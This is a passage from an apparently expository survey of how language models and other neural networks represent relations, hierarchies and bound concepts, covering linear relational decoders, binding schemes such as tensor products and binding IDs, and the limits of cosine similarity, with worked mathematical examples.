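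The collection of 79 relations includes related ones by design, and its table has clear blocks. One block contains the decoders for the country of a landmark and the language spoken in a country, and another contains those for the opposites of nouns and adjectives. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a broad property, such as "country of X", rather than a particular relation. The blocks also appear in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B.

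This goes further than swapping subject terms between two facts about the same country. A "country of X" decoder works for different kinds of subject, such as foods and cities. It is like a readout for red that works for both circles and stars in the coloured-shapes example.

Some blocks are less meaningful than others. The decoders for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all score around 0.65 on one another's pairs. The only answers are "man" and "woman", so a decoder that always gave the same one could score about 0.5. The decoder for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Another block contains relations that only require copying part of the subject's name, such as the relation from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after. A high score off the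 diagonal can therefore reflect shared spelling instead of shared meaning.

The model's properties also differ from the ones people would expect. The gender relations form two separate blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, authors and athletes. The relations that Christ and colleagues had grouped under "age" have almost nothing in common. They include the young of an animal, the birth year of a president and the age at which a famous person died. Their answers are words for animals, years and numbers, so there is little reason to expect a decoder for one of these relations to work for another.

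### New relations and arithmetic

A stronger test is whether the shared parts can produce a decoder for a relation absent from training. Christ and colleagues held out 20 relations from the larger collection and gave the network only the embeddings of those relations. The network did better than always giving the most common answer for 15 of them, and better than the Jacobian method for 12.

Most of this success was on new relations so similar to training relations that their decoders were interchangeable. The network could pick the right property from those it had learned, but could not combine them into a new one. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation embeddings did not help much.

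Results were very different on the mathematical dataset, which has 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", that apply to integers. The network averaged 0.96 over three runs on operations held out of training. These relations lie close together and follow a common rule, so the network can infer "plus 7" from nearby operations. No comparable rule connects a country's currency with its capital. When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation embeddings with random ones, performance on new pairs dropped drastically, although the network could still memorise its training pairs.

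Relations can therefore share parts in at least two ways. Several relations can use nearly the same map, as in the "country of X" block, or their maps can vary systematically, as they do for addition. The second is closer to composition, but so far the evidence for it comes from a very regular set of relations.

### Maps from a concept to its parent

Hierarchies let researchers compare one relation across very different subjects. Sakata and colleagues studied steps from child to parent, such as Tokyo to Japan and Shohei Ohtani to baseball player, in hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used averaged Jacobians to estimate a separate map for each level of each domain's hierarchy, twelve in all. They then inverted each map to get a direction for every parent, such as "part of Japan", in the space of the children.

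Accuracy here is the share of children whose vector has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To measure causality, the researchers subtracted the old parent's direction from a child's vector, added the direction of a new parent, and checked whether the model's output now favored the new parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were 0.75 for accuracy and 0.56 for causality. Directions from a linear classifier scored 0.55 and 0.35, and directions from averaging each parent's children scored 0.40 and 0.16. Edits along random directions of the same length almost never worked (0.0014).

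The maps were tested on parts of the hierarchy that were absent from training. They were less reliable for control than for decoding. In the larger Qwen3 14B, accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across domains, but causality was only 0.12 for organisms and research topics.

To estimate how many dimensions the maps need, the researchers kept only the strongest directions of each map. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy and causality were best with roughly 150 to 250 directions, or 4% to 6% of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The researchers found this range by comparing results on the test data, so it describes those results and is not a prediction for new data. It still suggests that "parent of" does not correspond to a single direction, since the map has to preserve enough detail to distinguish many possible parents.

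Sakata and colleagues then tested whether the domains could share maps:

| Maps in Llama 3.1 8B | Number of maps | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per level | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A single map retained most of the accuracy but lost a third of the causality. Separate maps for each domain helped much more than separate maps for each level. A map trained on one domain often recovered parents in another, but its directions were much worse at changing the model's answers there, and for some pairs of domains they almost never changed them.

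The subspaces that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them. The model thus seems to use partly different directions for "parent of" when the subject is a person than when it is a place. However, a Jacobian depends on the subject for which it is computed, so the different subspaces could reflect differences between people and places as well as different ways of encoding parents.

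The domains use different subspaces but seem to arrange their concepts similarly. Sakata and colleagues compared the arrangements using persistent homology, which expands a ball around every point and records the ball sizes at which groups merge and loops appear or disappear. The average distance between the records of two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a control made of random vectors or ordinary text. This comparison is too coarse to show that the domains share a detailed coordinate system, because any points that form clusters within clusters could have similar records.

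Edits to a single parent give better evidence that the levels fit together. In one case, changing only the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made the model rank Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. When the new country was on another continent, such edits in Llama 3.1 8B changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85% of cases. This is what one would expect if the direction for Morocco shares a component with the directions for other African countries.

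### The geometry of "is a kind of"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose an exact version of this idea. In their account, the vector of a more specific concept equals that of its parent plus a refinement at right angles to it. If $\ell_{\text{bird}}$ and $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ are the two vectors, then

$$(\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = 0.$$

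The same holds for fish. Subtracting the bird equation from the fish equation gives $(\ell_{\text{fish}} - \ell_{\text{bird}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = 0$, so moving from bird to fish leaves the readout for "animal" unchanged. Several categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). Park and colleagues checked this for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They used the output vectors with which Google's Gemma scores each possible next token.

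The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applies the method to other lists of words and finds similar right angles for joy and sadness, which one might expect to be opposites, and for categories of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The random categories also formed simplices. The post attributes these results to the high dimension of the space, where unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal.

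A simplified calculation shows why the test for parents and children is particularly easy to pass. Suppose that each concept's vector is the average of its words, and that four unrelated groups have orthogonal averages $c_1, \dots, c_4$ of length 1. Their artificial parent is $p = (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)/4$. Then $c_1 \cdot p$ and $p \cdot p$ are both 1/4, so

$$(c_1 - p) \cdot p = 0.$$

The right angle arises because the parent is built from its children, whatever the words mean. Comparing the children with the wrong parent would not reveal this problem. If $q$ is the average of four other unrelated groups, the cosine between $c_1 - q$ and $q$ is −0.45, so the artificial hierarchy still looks different from a shuffled one. Park and colleagues use a more complicated method than averaging to estimate their vectors, so the calculation does not reproduce their results exactly. But it shows that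 a control needs nonsense categories as well as shuffled parents.

The evidence that hierarchies shape embeddings is stronger. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. In their example of organisms, each step through the hierarchy reduces their measure of co-occurrence by about 71%. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy, the main patterns of variation follow the branches of the tree, starting with the largest. One pattern separates plants from animals, and smaller ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

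The reason is a symmetry like the one behind the circle of months. A word outside the animal branch is equally far from matching bird and fish words, so their contributions to a bird–fish pattern cancel. The predicted patterns matched word embeddings and Gemma's output vectors much better than versions with shuffled words did. A model built only from these co-occurrences also nearly passed Park and colleagues' test. Nava and Wyart therefore argue that the geometry does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

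*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) recovers a hierarchy without a decoder for "is a kind of". It estimates directions for attributes and infers that one concept belongs under another if the first extends far along the second's attribute directions. For animals in a Llama model, this method reached an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100, higher than with averaged vectors or random directions. Here "a dog is a mammal" follows from the attributes of dogs and mammals, much as a red circle counts as red because its vector includes the red axis.

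### A perfect score that random vectors would also get

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, propose a measure of how linearly a space encodes a relation. They join the vectors of two words, $a$ and $b$, into one vector $z = (a, b)$ with twice as many coordinates. They then look for a matrix $M$ that satisfies

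$$Mz = 0 \text{ for related pairs}, \qquad \lVert Mz \rVert^2 \ge 1 \text{ for unrelated pairs}.$$

If no matrix does this perfectly, they minimise the average of $\lVert Mz \rVert^2$ over the related pairs while keeping the condition on unrelated pairs. That minimum is the error. They tested 40 relations with at least 100 related pairs each, and formed the unrelated pairs by recombining the same words:

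| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional, such as singular to plural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational, such as verb to noun | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic, such as country to language | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic, such as part to whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

GloVe is an older method that gives each word one vector, while RoBERTa and ModernBERT are transformers. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that inflectional and derivational relations have near-perfect linear encodings. But the zeros behind this conclusion follow from the size and structure of the dataset.

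Take 100 one-to-one pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ in GloVe, whose vectors have 300 dimensions, so the joined vectors have 600. A matrix that sends every related pair to zero also sends every weighted sum of them to zero. It can give an unrelated pair $(a_i, b_j)$ a nonzero value unless that pair is itself such a sum:

$$(a_i, b_j) = \sum_k c_k\,(a_k, b_k).$$

Equating the first halves of the vectors gives $a_i = \sum_k c_k a_k$. If the 100 first words are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then $c_i$ must be 1 and all the other weights 0. The second halves then give $b_j = b_i$, which is false for two different words. Therefore no unrelated pair is a weighted sum of related ones, so a suitable matrix exists, and multiplying it by a large enough number satisfies the condition on all the unrelated pairs and makes the error exactly zero.

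This argument does not depend on what the words mean. One hundred random vectors in 300 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so pairs of random vectors would get the same perfect score. The published method searches a restricted set of matrices, but with 100 pairs, at least 200 of its 300 available directions send every related pair to zero. Random vectors would therefore still almost always have an error of zero.

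This still holds when a word has several partners, as long as no other word shares them. The largest derivational relation seems to be of this kind, since 101 words with two separate partners each would give its 202 related and 20,200 unrelated pairs.

Shared partners, by contrast, force a positive error. Suppose a list of countries and languages links Canada to English and French but links the United Kingdom only to English. Whatever the vectors are,

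$$(\text{UK}, \text{French}) = (\text{UK}, \text{English}) + (\text{Canada}, \text{French}) - (\text{Canada}, \text{English}).$$

The pair on the left is unrelated, so $M$ must give it a length of at least 1. The lengths for the three related pairs on the right must then add up to at least 1, and the squares of those lengths must add up to at least 1/3. Every embedding has at least this much error, however well it encodes languages.

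More generally, if the vectors on each side are linearly independent, an unrestricted matrix can map each word to any vector. The smallest possible error then depends only on which words the dataset links. This could explain why the three models have such similar errors, such as 0.331, 0.325 and 0.326 for one set of antonyms. GloVe's somewhat higher error on lexicographic relations could also come from its smaller vectors, since these relations average hundreds of related pairs and 300 dimensions give the matrix less freedom to fit them.

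The results therefore do not show that inflection is more linear than other relations, or that newer models encode relations more linearly. Testing the matrix on new pairs would fix much of the problem, because a matrix fitted to random vectors would not send a new related pair to zero. Repeating every measurement with random vectors would show how much of the error comes from the pattern of links.

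The conclusion about inflection may still be right. Hernandez and colleagues predicted superlatives for new adjectives with a faithfulness of 0.93, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* also found that linear maps handle word forms well. Those decoders come from a model's own computation and do not have the same guarantee of success.

### How far relations have their own operators

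Where a linear decoder exists, little of it seems to be specific to one relation. Much of what it does is bring out what the model already associates with the subject, and decoders for similar relations can do this with nearly the same matrix. The offset seems more specific, since it can separate capitals from largest cities. But it does this by favouring answers of a certain kind, and being a capital is a property that many cities share.

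Relations mostly share properties with similar relations. One decoder can serve many relations whose answers are countries, but gender works differently for occupations and for names, and the directions that control a person's category have little effect on places. Each property probably serves a family of related subjects and answers, rather than belonging to a universal list from which the model can assemble any relation. Arithmetic is the clearest case in which a few shared parts generate operators for new relations.

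This description leaves out relations such as that between a company and its chief executive, which models often complete correctly but nobody has decoded linearly. A model may look up such facts one at a time, or use a rule that spans several layers. Shared decoders work for countries and colours, but that is no reason to think these facts also use shared properties.

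## Binding: encoding which concept fills which role

Relation decoders recover facts that a model learned in training, such as the capital of France. Many other relations hold only in the current input, and binding is the encoding of these temporary pairings. For example, in a picture of a red circle and a blue square, red belongs to the circle, but the next picture may show a blue circle and a red square.

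Adding vectors cannot achieve it. As in the attribute code for coloured shapes, the two scenes come out the same:

$$(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}) = (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}).$$

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding the vectors for its concepts and roles. Two scenes that assign the same concepts to different roles then have the same sum, and no later computation on that sum, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. It arises even if the two concept vectors and two role vectors are all orthogonal, so it has little to do with storing more features than there are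 dimensions. Extra dimensions reduce interference noise but do not resolve the ambiguity.

Trained networks do seem to add vectors to some extent. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, found that a vision transformer's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball. Ten further examples showed the same effect, which was absent from the raw pixels. They also propose that a single "pink" vector turns a ball into a pink ball and an elephant into a pink elephant. If $f$ gives the network's vector for a picture and both rules held exactly, then

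$$f(\text{pink elephant}) + f(\text{ball}) = f(\text{elephant}) + f(\text{pink}) + f(\text{ball}) = f(\text{elephant}) + f(\text{pink ball}),$$

and the network could not tell which of the two things was pink. A network that can tell must depart from exact addition somewhere, and the information about binding lies in that departure.

### The argument for localist units

The pair code avoids the ambiguity by using one unit for each coloured shape. In *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, Bowers (2017) calls the catastrophe one of the key arguments for localist representations.

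Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, tested whether networks discover this solution themselves. They trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units to hold several words in memory at once. Each three-letter word combined one of ten first consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants. The network received the words one at a time and then had to turn on the output units for all of them together, regardless of their order.

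Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, describes the results in detail. A unit counted as localist for a letter if its activation for every word with that letter was at least 0.5 higher, or at least 0.5 lower, than for every word without it. The criterion for whole words was similar. With a vocabulary of 30 words and lists of seven, the networks had localist units for 21 of the words on average when the input format was the most difficult one. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and the networks learned units for letters instead:

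| Words per list | Final accuracy | Average number of localist letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The trend fits the hypothesis, since a network that holds only one word faces no ambiguity. But letter units do not solve the binding problem. The same units, those for b, a, n, c, o and p, are active for the pair "ban" and "cop" and for the pair "bop" and "can". If seven words have no letters in common, their 21 letters can form about 25 million lists. With 300 of the 1,000 possible words in the vocabulary, several thousand of those lists would consist entirely of known words. The less selective units must therefore encode which letters go together. With seven words, the networks mostly failed.

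In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks to recall lists of up to nine words in order. One network, trained on a vocabulary of 300 words, had units at least weakly selective for 23 of the 30 letters. Removing a unit that turned on for a letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. The network could also recall lists of new words.

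With a vocabulary of 30 words, the network learned to recall familiar lists without any such units, so a distributed code can also overcome the catastrophe. Bowers and colleagues suggest that this network resolved ambiguous blends by favouring words from its training vocabulary, which would explain why it failed on lists of new words. By comparison, a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right.

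Martin could not reproduce the 2014 result. None of Martin's networks had units as selective as those in the 2014 study, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. The replication used different training settings, partly because networks with the original settings failed to learn the hardest lists. Martin also found that large random starting weights, like those used in 2014, produce more selective units before training, which may make localist solutions easier to reach.

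Localist units can also appear when a network processes only one item at a time. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, found them in a network that learned to recognise people from several photographs each, shown one at a time. A localist unit is therefore weak evidence that a network needed it to keep several items apart.

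### Binding by multiplication

The best-known distributed solution multiplies vectors as well as adding them. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. If filler $i$ has the vector $f_i$ and its role has the vector $r_i$, the whole structure is

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top.$$

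Each term is an outer product, a table that contains every entry of $f_i$ multiplied by every entry of $r_i$.

To bind colours to shapes, one can treat each colour as a filler and the shape it belongs to as its role. Let red be (1, 2), blue (2, −1), circle (1, 1) and square (1, −1). A red circle and a blue square then give

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

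while a red square and a blue circle give

$$T' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the four original vectors gives (5, 1) in both cases, but the two tables differ. All four entries of each table help represent both objects, so the code is fully distributed over the units.

One finds the circle's colour by multiplying the table by the circle's vector. For the first scene, the result is (2, 4), which is the vector for red multiplied by 2, the squared length of the circle's vector.

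The answer contains no blue because the vectors for circle and square are orthogonal. If two role vectors of equal length had a cosine of 0.6, the same procedure would return red plus 0.6 times blue. Smolensky proves that if the role vectors are linearly independent, multiplying by a corrected vector orthogonal to all the other roles removes this error completely. The corrected readouts for "cat" and "happy" worked the same way.

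The choice of roles matters, however. Smolensky points out that with roles for first and second position, encoding the pairs "ab" and "cd" together produces the same encoding as "ad" and "cb". Roles that mean only "colour" and "shape" fail in the same way when there are two objects. Each colour needs a role that distinguishes its object from the others, such as the object's shape or its place in the scene.

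The main drawback is size. If fillers and roles have $d$ dimensions each, their product has $d^2$, which is a million for $d = 1{,}000$. Binding a third vector of the same size to each pair raises this to a billion.

The scheme also resembles a localist code. If each colour and each shape has its own unit, the table has one unit for each pair, which Smolensky treats as a special case of the tensor product. If the colours and shapes instead have orthogonal vectors of length 1 that mix several units, the result is a rotation of that code. Four colours and four shapes need 16 dimensions either way, and each pair has its own direction even when it does not have its own neuron.

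The distributed version can bind a new colour without a new unit, as long as the colour has a vector. It can also hold more fillers and roles than the dimensions allow without overlap, but errors increase gradually as their number grows.

### Binding without extra dimensions

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations compress the table back to $d$ numbers. They bind two vectors by circular convolution:

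$$(f \circledast r)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} f_j\, r_{k-j},$$

where an index below zero wraps around to the end of the vector. This adds up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals. In the example with two dimensions, the first number is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, and the second is the sum of the other two. The red circle and blue square become (6, 0), while the red square and blue circle become (0, 2), so the scenes remain distinct.

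Recovery is only approximate because two numbers cannot preserve everything in a table of four. To retrieve a filler, one convolves the stored vector with a copy of the role vector in which the entries after the first are in reverse order. If the vectors are random with length 1 and $m$ pairs are stored, the result is the correct filler plus noise about $\sqrt{m}$ times as long as the filler.

The noise points in a nearly random direction, so the result's dot product with each known filler is about 1 for the correct filler and typically about $\sqrt{(m+1)/d}$ in size for a wrong one. With ten pairs, the size for a wrong filler is about 0.10 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.33 in 100. A network that stores the possible fillers can therefore identify the correct one by choosing the largest dot product, provided that it has enough dimensions for the number of pairs and fillers.

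A simpler scheme gives each role a fixed matrix. With random rotations $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the first and second object, the scene becomes

$$A_1(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}) + A_2(v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}).$$

This also keeps $d$ dimensions, and a readout along $A_1 v_{\text{red}}$ tests whether the first object is red. The drawback is again interference, because every attribute now has two directions instead of one. Wattenberg and Viégas note that this resembles attention layers, which multiply the information they copy from other tokens by matrices before adding it to the residual stream. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether trained networks use tensor products or compressed versions of them. A study of the image and text model CLIP had largely negative results, while another study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

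### Neurons that look localist for some inputs

Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, built a model of spiking neurons that binds 100-dimensional vectors by circular convolution. Every neuron has a random preferred direction $p$, and the current that flows into it when the population represents a vector $x$ is

$$J = \alpha\,(p \cdot x) + J_b,$$

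where $\alpha$ and $J_b$ are constants for that neuron. The same neurons can represent "red", "square" or a whole structure, such as "colour" bound to "red" plus "shape" bound to "square".

Stewart and colleagues recorded 12 of these neurons with three sets of inputs: single shapes, names of categories, and coloured shapes. One neuron seemed localist when tested on single shapes, because it fired only for "triangle". But it also fired for the category name "colour" and for many different coloured shapes. Another neuron fired only for "square" among the single shapes, but for every category name and for every coloured shape that was not red.

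The neurons did not change between these tests. If each neuron fires for the 16% of random vectors that extend furthest along its preferred direction, then by chance 38% of neurons will fire for exactly one of four shapes, but only 0.2% will fire for exactly one of 50. Stewart and colleagues conclude that calling neurons localist or distributed makes sense only for a particular set of stimuli.

They also destroyed neurons in a population of 5,000, starting with those most sensitive to the vector for "circle". They could destroy half of the population before the representation of "circle" became significantly less accurate. The model is resilient partly because it was designed with 50 neurons per dimension and random preferred directions. The experiment shows that apparently localist neurons can be dispensable, but not that they are dispensable in brains or in networks that learn their own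 codes.

### Binding identifiers in language models

Unlike the schemes above, a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it need not fit a whole scene into one vector. For the text "Ann lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo," the vectors for "Ann" and "Rome" could both contain the same label, and those for "Ben" and "Oslo" a different one.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that language models do this. They call the labels binding IDs. If $e$ is an entity, $a$ its attribute and $k$ their shared label, the activations have the form

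$$Z_{E_k} = \Gamma_E(e, k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = \Gamma_A(a, k).$$

To answer a question about Ann, the model retrieves the attribute with Ann's label. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the activations of the two attributes, which in this example puts Oslo's vector in Rome's position and Rome's in Oslo's. The models kept the original pairs, as expected if each city's vector carries its label. A model that looked up cities by their position in the text would have paired Ann with Oslo after the swap.

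Wattenberg and Viégas describe the labels as lying in a small subspace of the residual stream. A fixed matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts them, and two tokens with vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_2.$$

No linear readout of the two vectors can test this condition, for the same reason that none can select just the red circle and the blue square from the attribute code. Attention can test it because it multiplies two tokens' vectors together, which lets it respond to any pair of matching labels.

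More recent experiments suggest that models use several methods to find a bound item, which challenges the view that they rely purely on its position in the context. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks. The positional mechanism works well for items near the beginning or end of the context, but becomes diffuse and unreliable in the middle. Models combine it with two mechanisms that give sharper signals. The lexical mechanism finds an item through the word bound to it, and the reflexive mechanism points to the item directly.

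These results can be consistent with the swapping experiment. If a label records that a pair came first or second, a swap moves that record along with the city, so a model could use order of mention without depending on the vector's current position. But a label that becomes less distinct in the middle of a long list would be less reliable than an arbitrary identifier. Because models use several mechanisms, a successful test with two pairs may not show how the same model handles twenty.

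### What binding does to the search for features

The linear account of features usually assumes that a concept has one direction wherever it occurs. Each binding scheme treats the direction for "red" differently:

| Scheme | Dimensions | Direction for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $d$ | The same in every scene, but the binding is lost |
| Tensor product | $d^2$ | Depends on the shape it belongs to |
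| Circular convolution | $d$ | Depends on the shape it belongs to |
| A fixed matrix for each role | $d$ | One for each role |
| Binding identifiers | $d$ per token | Can stay the same, alongside a label that varies |

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that this could distort the results of methods that search for features, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a network uses matrices for roles, an SAE would list $A_1 v_{\text{red}}$ and $A_2 v_{\text{red}}$ as unrelated features. They call such duplicates echo features. A network with 10,000 concepts and two roles would appear to have 20,000 features.

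Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. In a hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, a probe trained on a harmless word after a toxic one will learn the direction $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ may not make the model's output much less toxic, because the next word may depend more on whether the current token is toxic, which the model represents along $v$. This is one possible reason for the gap between decoding and control that Sakata and colleagues found for parents and children in hierarchies.

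Multiplicative schemes create the opposite difficulty because they give each ordered pair of concepts its own direction, and 10,000 concepts form 100 million ordered pairs. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur in one passage in a thousand, independently of each other, "inspiring architecture" occurs in one in a million, and an SAE may never learn a feature for it. Wattenberg and Viégas call features missed in this way "dark matter". They point to an SAE that found one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general, though ordinary feature splitting could produce the same result.

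These methods may miss binding identifiers for a different reason. The label that links Ann to Rome in one text could link a key to a drawer in the next, so it doesn't correspond to any property of the input that a person could name. Because the labels only need to differ from one another within a text, they may not form stable clusters that an SAE could find.

Wattenberg and Viégas present these arguments as conjectures based on idealised networks. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many of an SAE's features onto apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence of echoes. A simpler check is to train a probe to detect "red" in the first object a text mentions, then test it on the second. If "red" keeps the same direction for both objects, the probe should still work. If each role has its own matrix, the probe should fail, though a new one trained on second objects would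 succeed.

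## What cosine similarity keeps and what it loses

Most studies of embeddings compare vectors by cosine similarity. Cosine compares the vectors a network has stored, and researchers can compute it for localist codes as well as distributed ones. High cosines between related words therefore do not by themselves show that the network stores concepts in a distributed code.

### Shared features and interference

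Suppose two items $x$ and $y$ have the feature values $f_i$ and $g_i$, and the network stores feature $i$ along the unit direction $w_i$. The two activation vectors are $h_x = \sum_i f_i w_i$ and $h_y = \sum_j g_j w_j$, and their dot product is

$$h_x \cdot h_y = \sum_i f_i g_i + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i g_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first sum comes from features that both items have, and the second comes from interference between different features whose directions overlap. Dividing their total by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine.

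If two items each have $k$ active features with a value of 1 and share $s$ of them, the shared features contribute about $s/k$ to the cosine. Interference between random feature directions shifts the cosine by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, however many features are active. For $d = 1{,}000$ and 20 active features, two items that share five features have a cosine of about $0.25 \pm 0.03$. A single shared feature adds only 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from interference.

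In trained networks, the overlaps are not random. In the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, the vector for "Christmas" pointed towards those for the winter months, so a passage with "Christmas" and another with "December" could have a positive cosine without sharing a word. A high cosine can therefore come from related features as well as shared ones.

### One number for many attributes

Suppose a code has one unit each for royal, common, male and female. "King" turns on royal and male, "queen" turns on royal and female, and "man" turns on common and male. Then

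$$\cos(\text{king}, \text{queen}) = \cos(\text{king}, \text{man}) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

"King" shares its rank with "queen" and its sex with "man", but the two cosines are equal. If the attributes had different strengths, the cosines would differ, but you would need to know the strengths to interpret them. With dozens of attributes, many combinations give the same cosine. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. A dog's representation could be more similar to a cow's than to a car's because dogs and cows are both alive, because they are both natural, or because they have similar sizes or shapes.

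Cosine is also symmetric. The vectors for Paris and France have the same cosine in either order, even though "is the capital of" holds only from Paris to France. A relation decoder can treat the two directions differently because it applies a matrix to the subject's vector.

Cosines between offsets do preserve direction. Reversing one of two word pairs changes the sign of the cosine between their offsets. The dot product of two offsets is a combination of four ordinary dot products:

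$$(a^* - a) \cdot (b^* - b) = a^* \cdot b^* - a^* \cdot b - a \cdot b^* + a \cdot b.$$

Whether two relations are parallel therefore depends on several entries in the table of dot products, even though no single entry reveals it.

### What a full table of cosines determines

A rotation or reflection is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. Applying it to two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged:

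$$(Ru) \cdot (Rv) = u^\top R^\top R\, v = u \cdot v.$$

A rotation preserves the dot product $u \cdot v$ of any two vectors. Setting $u = v$ shows that it also preserves lengths, so it preserves all cosines. A localist code and its rotated version therefore have the same cosine between each pair of concepts, even if every neuron in the rotated version responds to every concept.

The converse also holds. Suppose two lists of vectors in the same space, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$, have the same dot products. Define a map that sends each weighted sum $\sum_i c_i x_i$ to $\sum_i c_i y_i$. The squared length of the first sum is

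$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i x_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, x_i \cdot x_j,$$

and the second sum has the same squared length because the dot products are equal. In particular, if two weighted sums of the $x_i$ are the same vector, so are the corresponding sums of the $y_i$, which means that the map is consistent. It preserves lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection, and one can extend it to the rest of the space.

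All the cosines and lengths therefore determine the embeddings up to rotation and reflection. They are enough to distinguish the pair code from the attribute code, and to determine whether a linear probe could separate red objects from the others and whether the step from red to green is the same for every shape. But they do not determine whether colours have their own neurons. That distinction matters in an MLP layer, but much less in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

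Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, so it can miss differences that a network encodes in length. Suppose the network represents a slightly furry animal by a short vector in the "furry" direction and a very furry animal by a long vector in the same direction. Their cosine similarity is 1, but a readout with a threshold could still tell them apart.

### Recovering attributes from similarities

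Because every rotation fits a similarity table equally well, finding meaningful dimensions in it requires an additional assumption. Mahner and colleagues assume that no item has a negative amount of any dimension. Their method approximates a table $S$ of non-negative similarities as

$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0,$$

where row $i$ of $W$ gives the amounts of each dimension in item $i$. Most rotations would introduce negative numbers, so this assumption rules them out.

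In the attribute code, two objects that share neither colour nor shape have a dot product of 0, so no dimension can be positive for both. Each dimension can therefore cover only objects of one colour or objects of one shape. With eight dimensions, the only exact solution is the four colours and four shapes. The method would give the same answer for a rotated version of the code, because rotation does not change the table. Recovering these dimensions therefore does not show that a network has a neuron for each one.

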